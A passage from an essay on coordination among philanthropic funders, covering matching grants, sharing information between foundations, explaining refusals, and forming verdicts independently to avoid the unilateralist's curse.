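Matching grants can bring in other donors, and they give those donors influence over the main funder's money. This influence is useful when a donor has noticed something the main funder missed, but matching also doubles the money behind a donor's mistake. The main funder can reduce this risk by offering matches only to groups it has already investigated, although it then loses some of the benefit of the donor's independent judgment.

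#### Sharing information but deciding separately

Funders who exchange information can avoid paying for the same work twice and warn each other about risks. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation try to "share notes", and the nuclear consortium is a more formal example. Sharing information costs much less than setting up a new foundation, and it is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose for the unilateralist's curse.

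Having several funders works best if they explain their refusals to each other. A proposal that another funder turned down may have a serious flaw, a risk that 80,000 Hours describes as a real problem for new grantmakers. But the first funder may only have lacked the time to investigate, or the grantee may have wanted money from someone else. A second funder that doesn't know the reason may reject a good project, or approve a dangerous one because it assumes the first funder was short of time.

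Funders can still become too alike if they exchange opinions before forming their own. They could share facts about an applicant at the start, such as past results or evidence of misconduct, but keep their verdicts private until each has reached one. A funder that wanted to support a project would then have good reason to hold back if most of the others judged it seriously harmful, but could go ahead if they only thought it unlikely to work.
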